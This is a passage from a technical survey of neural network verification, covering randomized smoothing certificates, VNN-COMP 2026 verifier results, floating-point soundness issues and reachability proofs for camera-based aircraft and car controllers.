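A hundred times more computation raises the cap on the certified radius by about a third. More noise would also raise it, but would obscure more of the image from the classifier. When Kumar and colleagues set the noise level σ to 1 on CIFAR-10, they could not certify the median test image at any radius.

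The confidence level refers only to the random noise. At 99.9%, the estimate of p is too high in at most one certification in a thousand. In the rest, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses, so it needs no assumption about which inputs will occur, unlike a bound on the failure rate.

*LipNeXt* argues that even this rate of false certificates is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more copies. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on the application, but the claim about copies seems overstated for clear votes. With 100,000 copies that all agree, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% confidence lowers the cap from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. A more practical difficulty is that the certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible noise. A deployed system votes on a finite sample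 for each decision, so a close vote may come out differently.

Smoothing works for large networks because it only has to run them. The number of neurons, the kinds of layers and the looseness of bounds don't enter the calculation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, certifies a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies per image. But smoothing takes a lot of computing time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of runs in the tens or hundreds of thousands per image. If each run took a millisecond, 100,000 of them in sequence would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a car's braking system.

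### What GARD-funded teams found

GARD's solicitation asked for defences with performance bounds, and some of its teams published bounds, mostly for randomised smoothing. The study by Kumar and colleagues at the University of Maryland was part of this work, and its main result is negative. If an attacker spreads a change evenly over all the pixels, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers about three brightness levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it covers less than half a level, which is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

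In general, the change to each input value that the certificate covers shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. Kumar and colleagues proved that replacing the normal distribution with another cannot remove this dependence if the noise is independent across values and has the same symmetric distribution for each.

A larger picture of the same scene contains more redundant information, so a classifier might tolerate more noise. When the team compared CIFAR-10 images with versions shrunk to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, the certificates improved with resolution enough to offset the 1/√d effect. But real high-resolution datasets usually pose harder tasks. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Euclidean radius hardly grew, so the change per pixel that the certificate covered fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness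 via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) later tried to ease the problem by smoothing in spaces with fewer dimensions.

GARD also funded *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which extends certificates from a classifier's label to its confidence, and *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021), which adds the noise to the network's internal representation of an image. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is about training the underlying classifier on noisy images.

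Defences without a certificate could report better results, but those results did not hold up against stronger attacks. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), also supported by GARD, proposed "honeypots", in which the defender trains the network to misclassify any image that contains a particular hidden pattern. Attack algorithms search for the easiest way to change the label, so they tend to land near this deliberate weakness. The altered image then produces activity inside the network similar to the activity the pattern causes, and a detector rejects it. The detector scored at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing.

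In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced this score to 0.02 while keeping changes to the image within the original limit of 8/255. The detector in the base version of the defence caught none of the attacks, even when allowed to reject 10% of normal images. Carlini adapted standard techniques to evade the detector as well as change the label, and finished two and a half hours after first inspecting the code. A variant of the attack worked without information about what the detector checked for.

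The honeypot team added Carlini's results to its paper and tried two remedies on handwritten digits. One used several hidden patterns at once, and the other used a detector that checks a changing random 5% of the neurons. Random checking cut one attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40%. The team called these results preliminary and left stronger attacks to future work. A sound certificate at the same radius would have ruled out Carlini's attack in advance, but the best certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 provide certificates at 8/255 for only a minority of images.

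### Pixel distances and physical attacks

Certified training and randomised smoothing, like all robustness proofs based on distance, don't protect against an attacker who makes changes larger than the certified distance. For example, a sticker might cover 5 × 5 pixels of a small colour image and change each of the 75 values there by half the brightness range. The Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original is 4.3, about twice the largest radius that smoothing could certify with σ = 0.5 and a million noisy copies. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value doesn't cover the sticker either, since it changes some values by about 128 levels. Most of the image is untouched, and a person could easily recognise the object.

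The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP shows the same gap. Its proposers mention that real signs can be partly hidden from view, but their specifications let each pixel change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. Much larger differences occur without any attacker. According to Ladner and colleagues, the most accurate of the three networks recognises 96.45% of German signs, the kind it was trained on. On the sign types that the countries share, its accuracy falls to 88.17% for Belgian signs and 81.50% for Chinese ones. A proof that covers small pixel changes to a German sign does not predict the network's accuracy on another country's signs.

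*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Enlarging the certified radius alone would not fix this. A radius large enough to include images altered by a sticker would also include images in which the same total change, distributed differently, turns one object into another, and no classifier should give all of those images the same label.

A more promising option is to include the shape of the attack in the specification. Levine and Feizi, who also co-wrote the University of Maryland study, did this for patches in a separate 2020 paper. Their classifier votes on narrow strips of the image instead of noisy copies. A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 overlapping four-pixel strips if strips can wrap around the edge. A sticker five pixels wide touches at most eight of them. It can switch one vote per touched strip from the leading label to the runner-up,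 so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe whatever the sticker looks like and wherever it is. However, the defender has to fix the size and number of stickers in advance. Two stickers of this size can touch 16 strips, so a safe lead would have to exceed 32 votes, but there are only 32 votes in total.

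## What verifiers can do in practice

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it. VNN-COMP provides the broadest measurements of what current verifiers achieve. DARPA's ANSR programme supported part of the work behind the 2026 edition.

### The 2026 results

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose between 64 processor cores without a GPU and fewer cores with one, and ten of the 13 tools used a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, for example 20 seconds for each of safeNLP's sentence boxes and an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 problem. The organisers award 10 points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each wrong one. They then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark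 with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report these totals:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
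| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. About a third of these came from safeNLP, whose classifiers have only 128 ReLU neurons. Without that benchmark the share is 91%. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 207 involve images, and 77 of those concern small vision transformers.

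SuperSimple, the basic tool that never branches, shows roughly what a non-specialist could achieve. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The additional techniques in the leading tools therefore help mostly with proving properties that are true.

### Why the yearly scores do not measure progress

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. That year had 16 regular benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600. Even as a percentage of the maximum, scores from the two years are not comparable, because each depends on the other entrants. In 2026, α,β-CROWN received only 61.5 points for the vision transformers because ACT reported a proof for all 200 of them. This one result accounts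 for more than two thirds of the points that α,β-CROWN missed.

The problems change too. Entrants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, and the VGG-16, power-grid and Relusplitter benchmarks moved from the extended track to the main ranking after 2025. Proposers also select problems for difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can certify. The transformer benchmark leaves out easy images and any image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample. The share of problems solved is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary images a verifier could certify.

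Teams also supply their own settings. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers emphasize that their tool works without tuning. Users with a new network don't have settings prepared for it and may get worse results than they would expect from the ranking. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning and designing benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

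### Networks of different sizes

α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest, show how little difficulty depends on the number of parameters:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
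| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, from those that let one pixel change to those that let every input value change. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. This is impressive for a network of that size, but the benchmark's description does not state how far each value may move. If the changes are small enough, most of the network's neurons stay active or inactive throughout, and the verifier has few cases to consider.

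The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Their input is a CIFAR-10 image in which every value can change by up to 1/255. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left more than a third unresolved. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. The two benchmarks also differ in how their proposers selected the problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. But they show that proving a property of a 138-million-parameter network doesn't imply that verifiers can handle every smaller one.

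The lattice networks are another example. Their largest weight matrices consist mostly of zeros, and each network has only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Five tools settled all 32 problems. In the traffic-sign networks, many neurons output only −1 or +1. If a small change to the image can push a neuron's sum across zero, its output can jump by 2, which makes the bounds very loose. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, although many of them are false.

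### Vibecheck

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program from their instructions. Development took two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines established techniques, including bound propagation and adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound procedure that they call "maybe new".

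Vibecheck was first or joint first on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It settled 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, whose nine-person team builds on methods published since 2018. An older tool from the Stony Brook group, nnenum, finished eleventh, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only 13 benchmarks. Even so, Vibecheck's result suggests that programming effort used to limit how good a verifier a small group could build, and that coding agents have made this much less of a constraint.

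It does not show that someone without expertise could do the same. Bak has worked on network verification for years, helps to organise VNN-COMP and proposed several of its benchmarks. The task also suits a coding agent unusually well, because past problems are public and a program can check a counterexample immediately. The mathematical obstacles also remain. Vibecheck settled only 111 of the 200 transformer problems, and it gained on α,β-CROWN mainly by avoiding a penalty on one benchmark, not by solving problems that no other tool had solved.

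If two people can produce a competitive verifier in two months, users may soon have many verifiers to choose from, including some whose code nobody has read closely. Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the regular track. That is good evidence that it works correctly, but it comes from testing, and verification is meant to provide stronger assurance than testing can.

### Wrong answers

The organisers check counterexamples but not proofs, so a false proof costs a tool points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

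SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as proved, although its developer says such answers are unsound. These answers earned credit for 204 proofs. One was for a cGAN problem that no other tool settled, so SobolBox received 10 points for a property that probably no one has proved.

ACT's 200 transformer proofs also need independent confirmation. ACT proved 77 more of these properties than α,β-CROWN did, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its proposers removed most of the images with counterexamples.

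The last column of the results table counts both false proofs and faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the safeNLP benchmark, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 there. The penalty for an error is 150 points, but a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT lost all its points on the two benchmarks where it made errors and still came fourth.

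Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One consists of the 3-SAT networks with known answers, which can also expose a verifier that reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause count as true, and it can also pass the test that each variable is 0 or 1 once straight lines replace the ReLUs. A tool that only computes bounds from this approximation and never branches should therefore be unable to prove that a formula has no solution. SuperSimple received credit for 31 such proofs and gave 14 wrong answers on the same benchmark. It probably treats an upper limit of exactly 1 as proof that the output stays below 1. If so, the 31 proofs are also invalid.

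The other is SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed. It contains 60 artificial problems, and in many of them the designers hid a counterexample that standard attacks rarely find. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these, the hidden counterexample shows that the proof is wrong. The tools proved 14 of the properties, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 others, taking between 20 seconds and two minutes for each. Vibecheck found 39 of these. CORA found none, but it made no false claims, which is all that soundness requires. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, all on properties with a confirmed counterexample.

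α,β-CROWN's only penalty of the year came on its own team's benchmark, on the one problem that nobody settled. The error was probably an invalid counterexample, since a false proof would have gone unchallenged.

The organisers sometimes cannot tell which answer is right when one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample for the same property. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's limits, so both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, but the output could miss the required violation by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relied on this tolerance still earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

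This seems to have happened in an extended-track benchmark on adaptive cruise control. The benchmark has 50 problems, but α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. That makes 51, so both tools earned full points for contradictory answers on at least one problem.

### The network that actually runs

These close calls arise because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) leaves it unchanged. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Order also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both. A GPU divides long sums among many cores and may add the parts in a different order each time, so a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

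*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. Its experiments show how an attacker could exploit the difference. In outline, a few neurons compute a sum like the one above and use the result as a switch. The exact result, 1, leaves the network's answers unchanged, while 0 swaps the labels. A proof about the exact network covers only the first case, but on a machine whose rounding produces 0, the network misclassifies most inputs. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

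Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network would still round. Interval bounds that allow for rounding can cover the deployed network's output if the order of additions that gives the most extreme result is known, but it generally is not. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has limited rounding error, could make practically sound verification possible.

Floating-point error can make a verifier wrong even when the network is not malicious. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an ordinary trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs and found nearby counterexamples. They also built networks that led an incomplete verifier to false conclusions.

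Rounding seems to matter much less often when no attacker is looking for such cases. When Manino and colleagues translated older VNN-COMP problems into C code, the known counterexamples still worked for 206 of 208 false properties. They had no similar check for the true properties. The networks were also small, and rounding errors can add up more in large ones.

Some verifiers do account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. In 2025 it competed on a machine without a GPU, but in 2026 the team switched to one with a GPU. Gaining speed can therefore mean giving up this form of soundness.

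Another option is to verify the C code itself with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 problems. With 15 minutes per problem, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, while CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. The networks taken from VNN-COMP have between 64 and 512 neurons, which is at the upper limit of what such tools can handle. CBMC settled 80 of the 296 problems about networks trained for control tasks, and the other seven tools settled none. No tool settled any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities.

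The same study shows that verifiers can have bugs. ESBMC's performance appeared to jump in 2022 and 2023, but many of the new "safe" verdicts were wrong because of a mistake in one of its algorithms. Its developers discovered the mistake only when they had a set of neural network problems with known answers. After they fixed it, the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

The verified file may also differ from the program on the device. VNN-COMP uses ONNX, a common file format for networks, which does not fix the order of arithmetic operations. A compiler turns the file into instructions for a particular chip and may rearrange the calculation for speed. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that a compromised compiler could also insert a backdoor. A proof about the original file covers the compiled program only if someone also shows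 that the two behave alike.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could make its results easier to trust by producing a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program could check without repeating the search.

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the requirement is f ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound proved this in three cases. The certificate would list the cases and, for each, how to combine the known inequalities into a proof. When both neurons are active, f equals 2x₁, so doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives f ≤ 2. When the first neuron is inactive, f is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, and adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 to half of −x₂ ≤ 1 again gives f ≤ 2. The checker only has to confirm, in exact arithmetic, that the cases cover all allowed inputs and that the sums are right.

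The storage and computing time that certificates require depend mainly on the number of cases. Each split adds a case to the certificate, and Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for ACAS Xu property 1. If every case required one eight-byte number for each of the 300 neurons, the certificates would take about 3.6 gigabytes. This is a rough estimate, and a modern verifier with tighter bounds should need far fewer cases. But the verifier also has to record the proof steps during the search, and exact arithmetic is slower than the GPU calculations used to find the proof.

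VNN-COMP does not require certificates yet. Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal and cite research on producing them dating back to 2022. The competition for ordinary software verifiers already penalises verdicts without a valid proof, but Manino and colleagues point out that it checks those proofs with other software verifiers, which can also be wrong. A small checker that had itself been proved correct would be more convincing. Even then, a certificate for the network on real numbers would not solve the rounding problem unless its inequalities also accounted for the deployed program's arithmetic.

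## Networks that steer vehicles

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own future inputs, because each command changes the vehicle's position and therefore what its sensors record next. A small error can carry a car off the road if it recurs, and the next command may correct a large error before it does any harm. Engineers therefore want proofs that cover the whole loop of sensor, network and vehicle over many seconds of driving.

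### One cycle of the loop

The reachable set contains every state a vehicle can reach from given starting states. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the vehicle is safe. If it does contain one, the result doesn't show whether the vehicle could reach that state.

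Take an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, update this state every 0.05 seconds with two equations of motion. For an aircraft with 5 metres between its front and back wheels, these come to

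p⁺ = p + 0.25 sin θ and θ⁺ = θ + 0.05 tan φ,

where φ is the steering angle and the angles are in radians. One cycle of verification could go like this:

1. The verifier starts with a set of states, for example p between 2 and 2.2 metres and θ between 0° and 1°.
2. If the steering network works from camera images, a generative network supplies the images that go with these states.
3. Bound propagation gives limits on the command for all those images. Suppose the steering angle lies between −2.1° and −1.4°.
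4. The equations of motion turn the states and commands into the next set, with p between 2 and 2.205 metres and θ between −0.11° and 0.93°.
5. The verifier checks this set for unsafe states and starts the next cycle from it.

A specification for the loop usually requires the vehicle to avoid the unsafe states at every step and to reach a goal at some step. If the computed set stops changing from one step to the next, the proof also covers all later steps.

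### How the bounds come to prove nothing

A simpler version of the aircraft example shows how the over-approximation grows. Suppose the aircraft is a distance p from the centre line, and the network's command moves it sideways by u = −0.5p in each step. The new distance is p − 0.5p = 0.5p, so the distance halves with each step.

A verifier that handles the network and the motion separately misses this. If p lies between −1 and 1, it finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the new distance between −1.5 and 1.5. This allows for an aircraft that is one metre to the right and steers further right, which the network never does. The same mistake recurs at every step:

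| Step | Largest true distance from the centre line (m) | Computed limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.59 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 11.39 |

If the runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre line, the verifier can no longer prove after six steps that the aircraft is on the runway, even though the aircraft is by then within 2 centimetres of the centre line.

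Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. They also describe multi-step error, which arises when a verifier divides the states into a grid and rounds each computed set up to whole cells. In their example, a car has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres in that time. But if the car could cross into the next cell, the verifier has to treat every position in that cell as possible, including the far end. In the calculation, the car can therefore advance a whole cell per step and cover nearly 60 metres in five seconds, whereas a real car at 0.3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres.

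With this method, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe, not even those with an almost stationary car far from the obstacle. They then joined several cycles into one large network and rounded only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe by joining two cycles and 2,669 by joining three. Simulations had found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three cycles took too much computation.

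Lowering the control rate from 20 to 5 commands per second reduced the undecided share from 39% to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. The lower rate made the controller easier to verify but slightly worse at avoiding collisions, with 4.4% more unsafe cells.

### Star sets and NNV

Star sets reduce one-step error by keeping track of how a command depends on the state. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all the points

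x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a central point and each v is a direction in which x can vary. The numbers α determine how far x moves in each direction, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit them. In the simple steering example, the distance is p = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and the command is −0.5α, with the same α. Their sum is 0.5α, which is correct.

A linear layer maps a star set exactly to another star set. The verifier applies the layer to c and to each direction, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. For a ReLU neuron whose input can be negative or positive, the exact method splits the set in two. The approximate method keeps one set and adds a variable for the neuron's output, constrained by the triangle around the ReLU's graph.

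Cai and colleagues measured the benefit on the taxiing problem. Starting from a single cell, interval bounds gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, star sets gave 40, and star sets with two joined cycles gave 25. When the aircraft could start almost anywhere on the runway, the reachable sets stopped changing at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively.

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is an open-source MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University that uses star sets. Its first version already handled networks that control a system with known equations of motion. NNV 2.0 added recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. The 2026 version, NNV3, extends star sets to other kinds of data and specification:

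- ModelStar lets a network's weights vary, for example because a device stores them with fewer digits. With changes as large as 8-bit rounding in one layer, it proved that a digit classifier still labels 69 of 100 test images correctly. An earlier method proved 13.
- VolumeStar handles video and three-dimensional scans. It proved robustness for 7 of 10 four-frame clips of digits.
- GraphStar covers networks that work on graphs, such as a model of a power grid.
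- FairNNV checks fairness. For 87% to 89% of the people sampled from a census dataset, it proved that changing only the sensitive attribute leaves the prediction the same.
- A sampling mode deals with networks that are too large for a sound analysis. On an object detector, it gave 99.9% confidence that the computed set contains the output for a new input with at least 99.9% probability.

A vehicle would need a stronger guarantee than the sampling mode offers. If a camera takes 20 images per second, a failure probability of 0.1% per image allows one failure every 50 seconds on average. Tumlin and colleagues describe their tests, which DARPA partly funded, as feasibility demonstrations. None of the tests includes a vehicle in a control loop, and NNV3 does not yet handle the attention layers of transformers. The group has begun rebuilding the tool in Python as n2v, which first entered VNN-COMP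 in 2026.

### Taxiing by camera

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway, for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

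In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They ran the system for 30 seconds at a time, choosing the starting position, heading, time of day, clouds and rain at random. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

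The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, at an intersection where another runway hid the markings, and on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon problem, which disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate. All of these runs succeeded, so the network was at fault and not the controller.

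The researchers then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from more varied conditions. In simulated tests, which do not amount to a proof, the best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the intersection. That is about one runway departure per 80 minutes of simulated taxiing, though the runs began from difficult positions.

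Katz, Corso and colleagues proved two properties of a taxiing controller that sees images of only 8 × 16 pixels. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and used a generative network in place of the camera. In this model, an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches an area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. From almost any position with a small heading error, it never leaves the runway. The edges of this runway are 10 metres from the centre line, so staying on it is much easier than meeting Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

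The proof covers only images that this generator can produce, as with other generators. Its training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof would probably miss the intersection and shadow failures that Fremont and colleagues found. Katz, Corso and colleagues also narrowed the range of the generator's two environmental inputs after their first results, because extreme values often produced distorted images. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded this work, so it is not one of Assured Autonomy's results.

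### Proofs for collision avoidance and braking

Proofs are easier when the network receives measurements instead of images. The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier concern the network's advice. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) also verified what happens when an aircraft follows such advice. They proved that networks inspired by the ACAS X family keep aircraft from colliding, as long as both aircraft move within stated limits. When the researchers relaxed these limits, they could no longer rule out unsafe encounters.

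*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the most complete result for images so far. It settles all 10,000 cells of the braking problem, 39% of which Cai and colleagues left undecided, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions from the other 3,464. Much of the improvement came from working backwards, by computing which earlier states could lead to a collision and showing that the car cannot be in any of them. This settled 3,774 of the safe cells. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a GPU, almost all of it for cells the earlier method left open.

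Most of the unsafe cells are poor evidence about the network, because the car would collide there under any controller. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, a collision is unavoidable in about 31% of the state space, and the cells with collisions make up 35%.

Those results are for greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions starting from 3,498 others. Nearly all the remaining cells are still unanalysed. For this work they trained a new image generator whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. It reproduces images it was not trained on better than the older generators do, but its training and test images all came from a simulator, and nobody has proved that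 it matches a real camera.

They also replaced the perception network's attention layers with convolutional ones, which verifiers handle better. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for the convolutional network and 10 for the original attention network. However, the attention network estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38.

### Trials with real vehicles

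DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on trials of three vehicles at the end of Assured Autonomy's first phase:

- Boeing ran a small test aircraft on the ground with monitoring tools from Collins Aerospace, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT. When an obstacle appeared, the system detected it and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.
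- HRL Laboratories and the US Army tested a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. It had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. A learned component sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into ground and everything else, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from a mathematical model.
- Northrop Grumman tested an underwater vehicle with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. It inspected structures on the seafloor without having a map of the area.

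DARPA states that HRL verified its laser component against "mathematical correctness properties" but does not name the properties. The main result for the underwater vehicle was that it needed less time and energy for its mission, which is a performance gain, not evidence of safety. DARPA does not report the number of runs or the failure rate for any of the three vehicles. The trials therefore show that the tools can work on real vehicles, but not how reliably. Neema, the programme manager, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the tools.

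### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Neema's plan for Assured Autonomy called for monitors that detect when the assumptions behind a proof fail. Vanderbilt University's project built monitors that mostly use inductive conformal prediction, according to its *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*.

In its basic form, this method needs a set of ordinary examples kept out of training and a score for how unusual an example is. When a new image arrives, the monitor counts how many of the examples are at least as unusual. If 9 out of 999 are, including the new image gives 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. A monitor that raises the alarm at 1% or below gives a false alarm for at most 1% of images that come from the same distribution as the examples. At 20 images per second, that could mean 12 false alarms a minute, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images.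 The calculation also doesn't limit how many problems the monitor misses, because an image can look ordinary and still mislead the network.

Vanderbilt University aimed for a low rate of false alarms and a very low rate of missed problems, but reports no measured value for either. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* also reports no measured rates for the monitors in the vehicle trials. Another DARPA-funded study, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), addresses the related problem of combining several monitors when a proof depends on several assumptions.

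A monitor needs examples of failure to limit how many failures it misses. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates a monitor on recorded failures and tests it on simulated taxiing. If the acceptable miss rate is δ, the monitor needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, or at least 100 for a rate of 1%. With fewer, it can meet the target only by always raising the alarm. The failures also have to be representative. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a detector learned to predict when TaxiNet would fail, but it did poorly on a runway with yellow lines because its training data included no such runway. Yellow lines also caused errors in TaxiNet, so the detector and the network shared a weakness.

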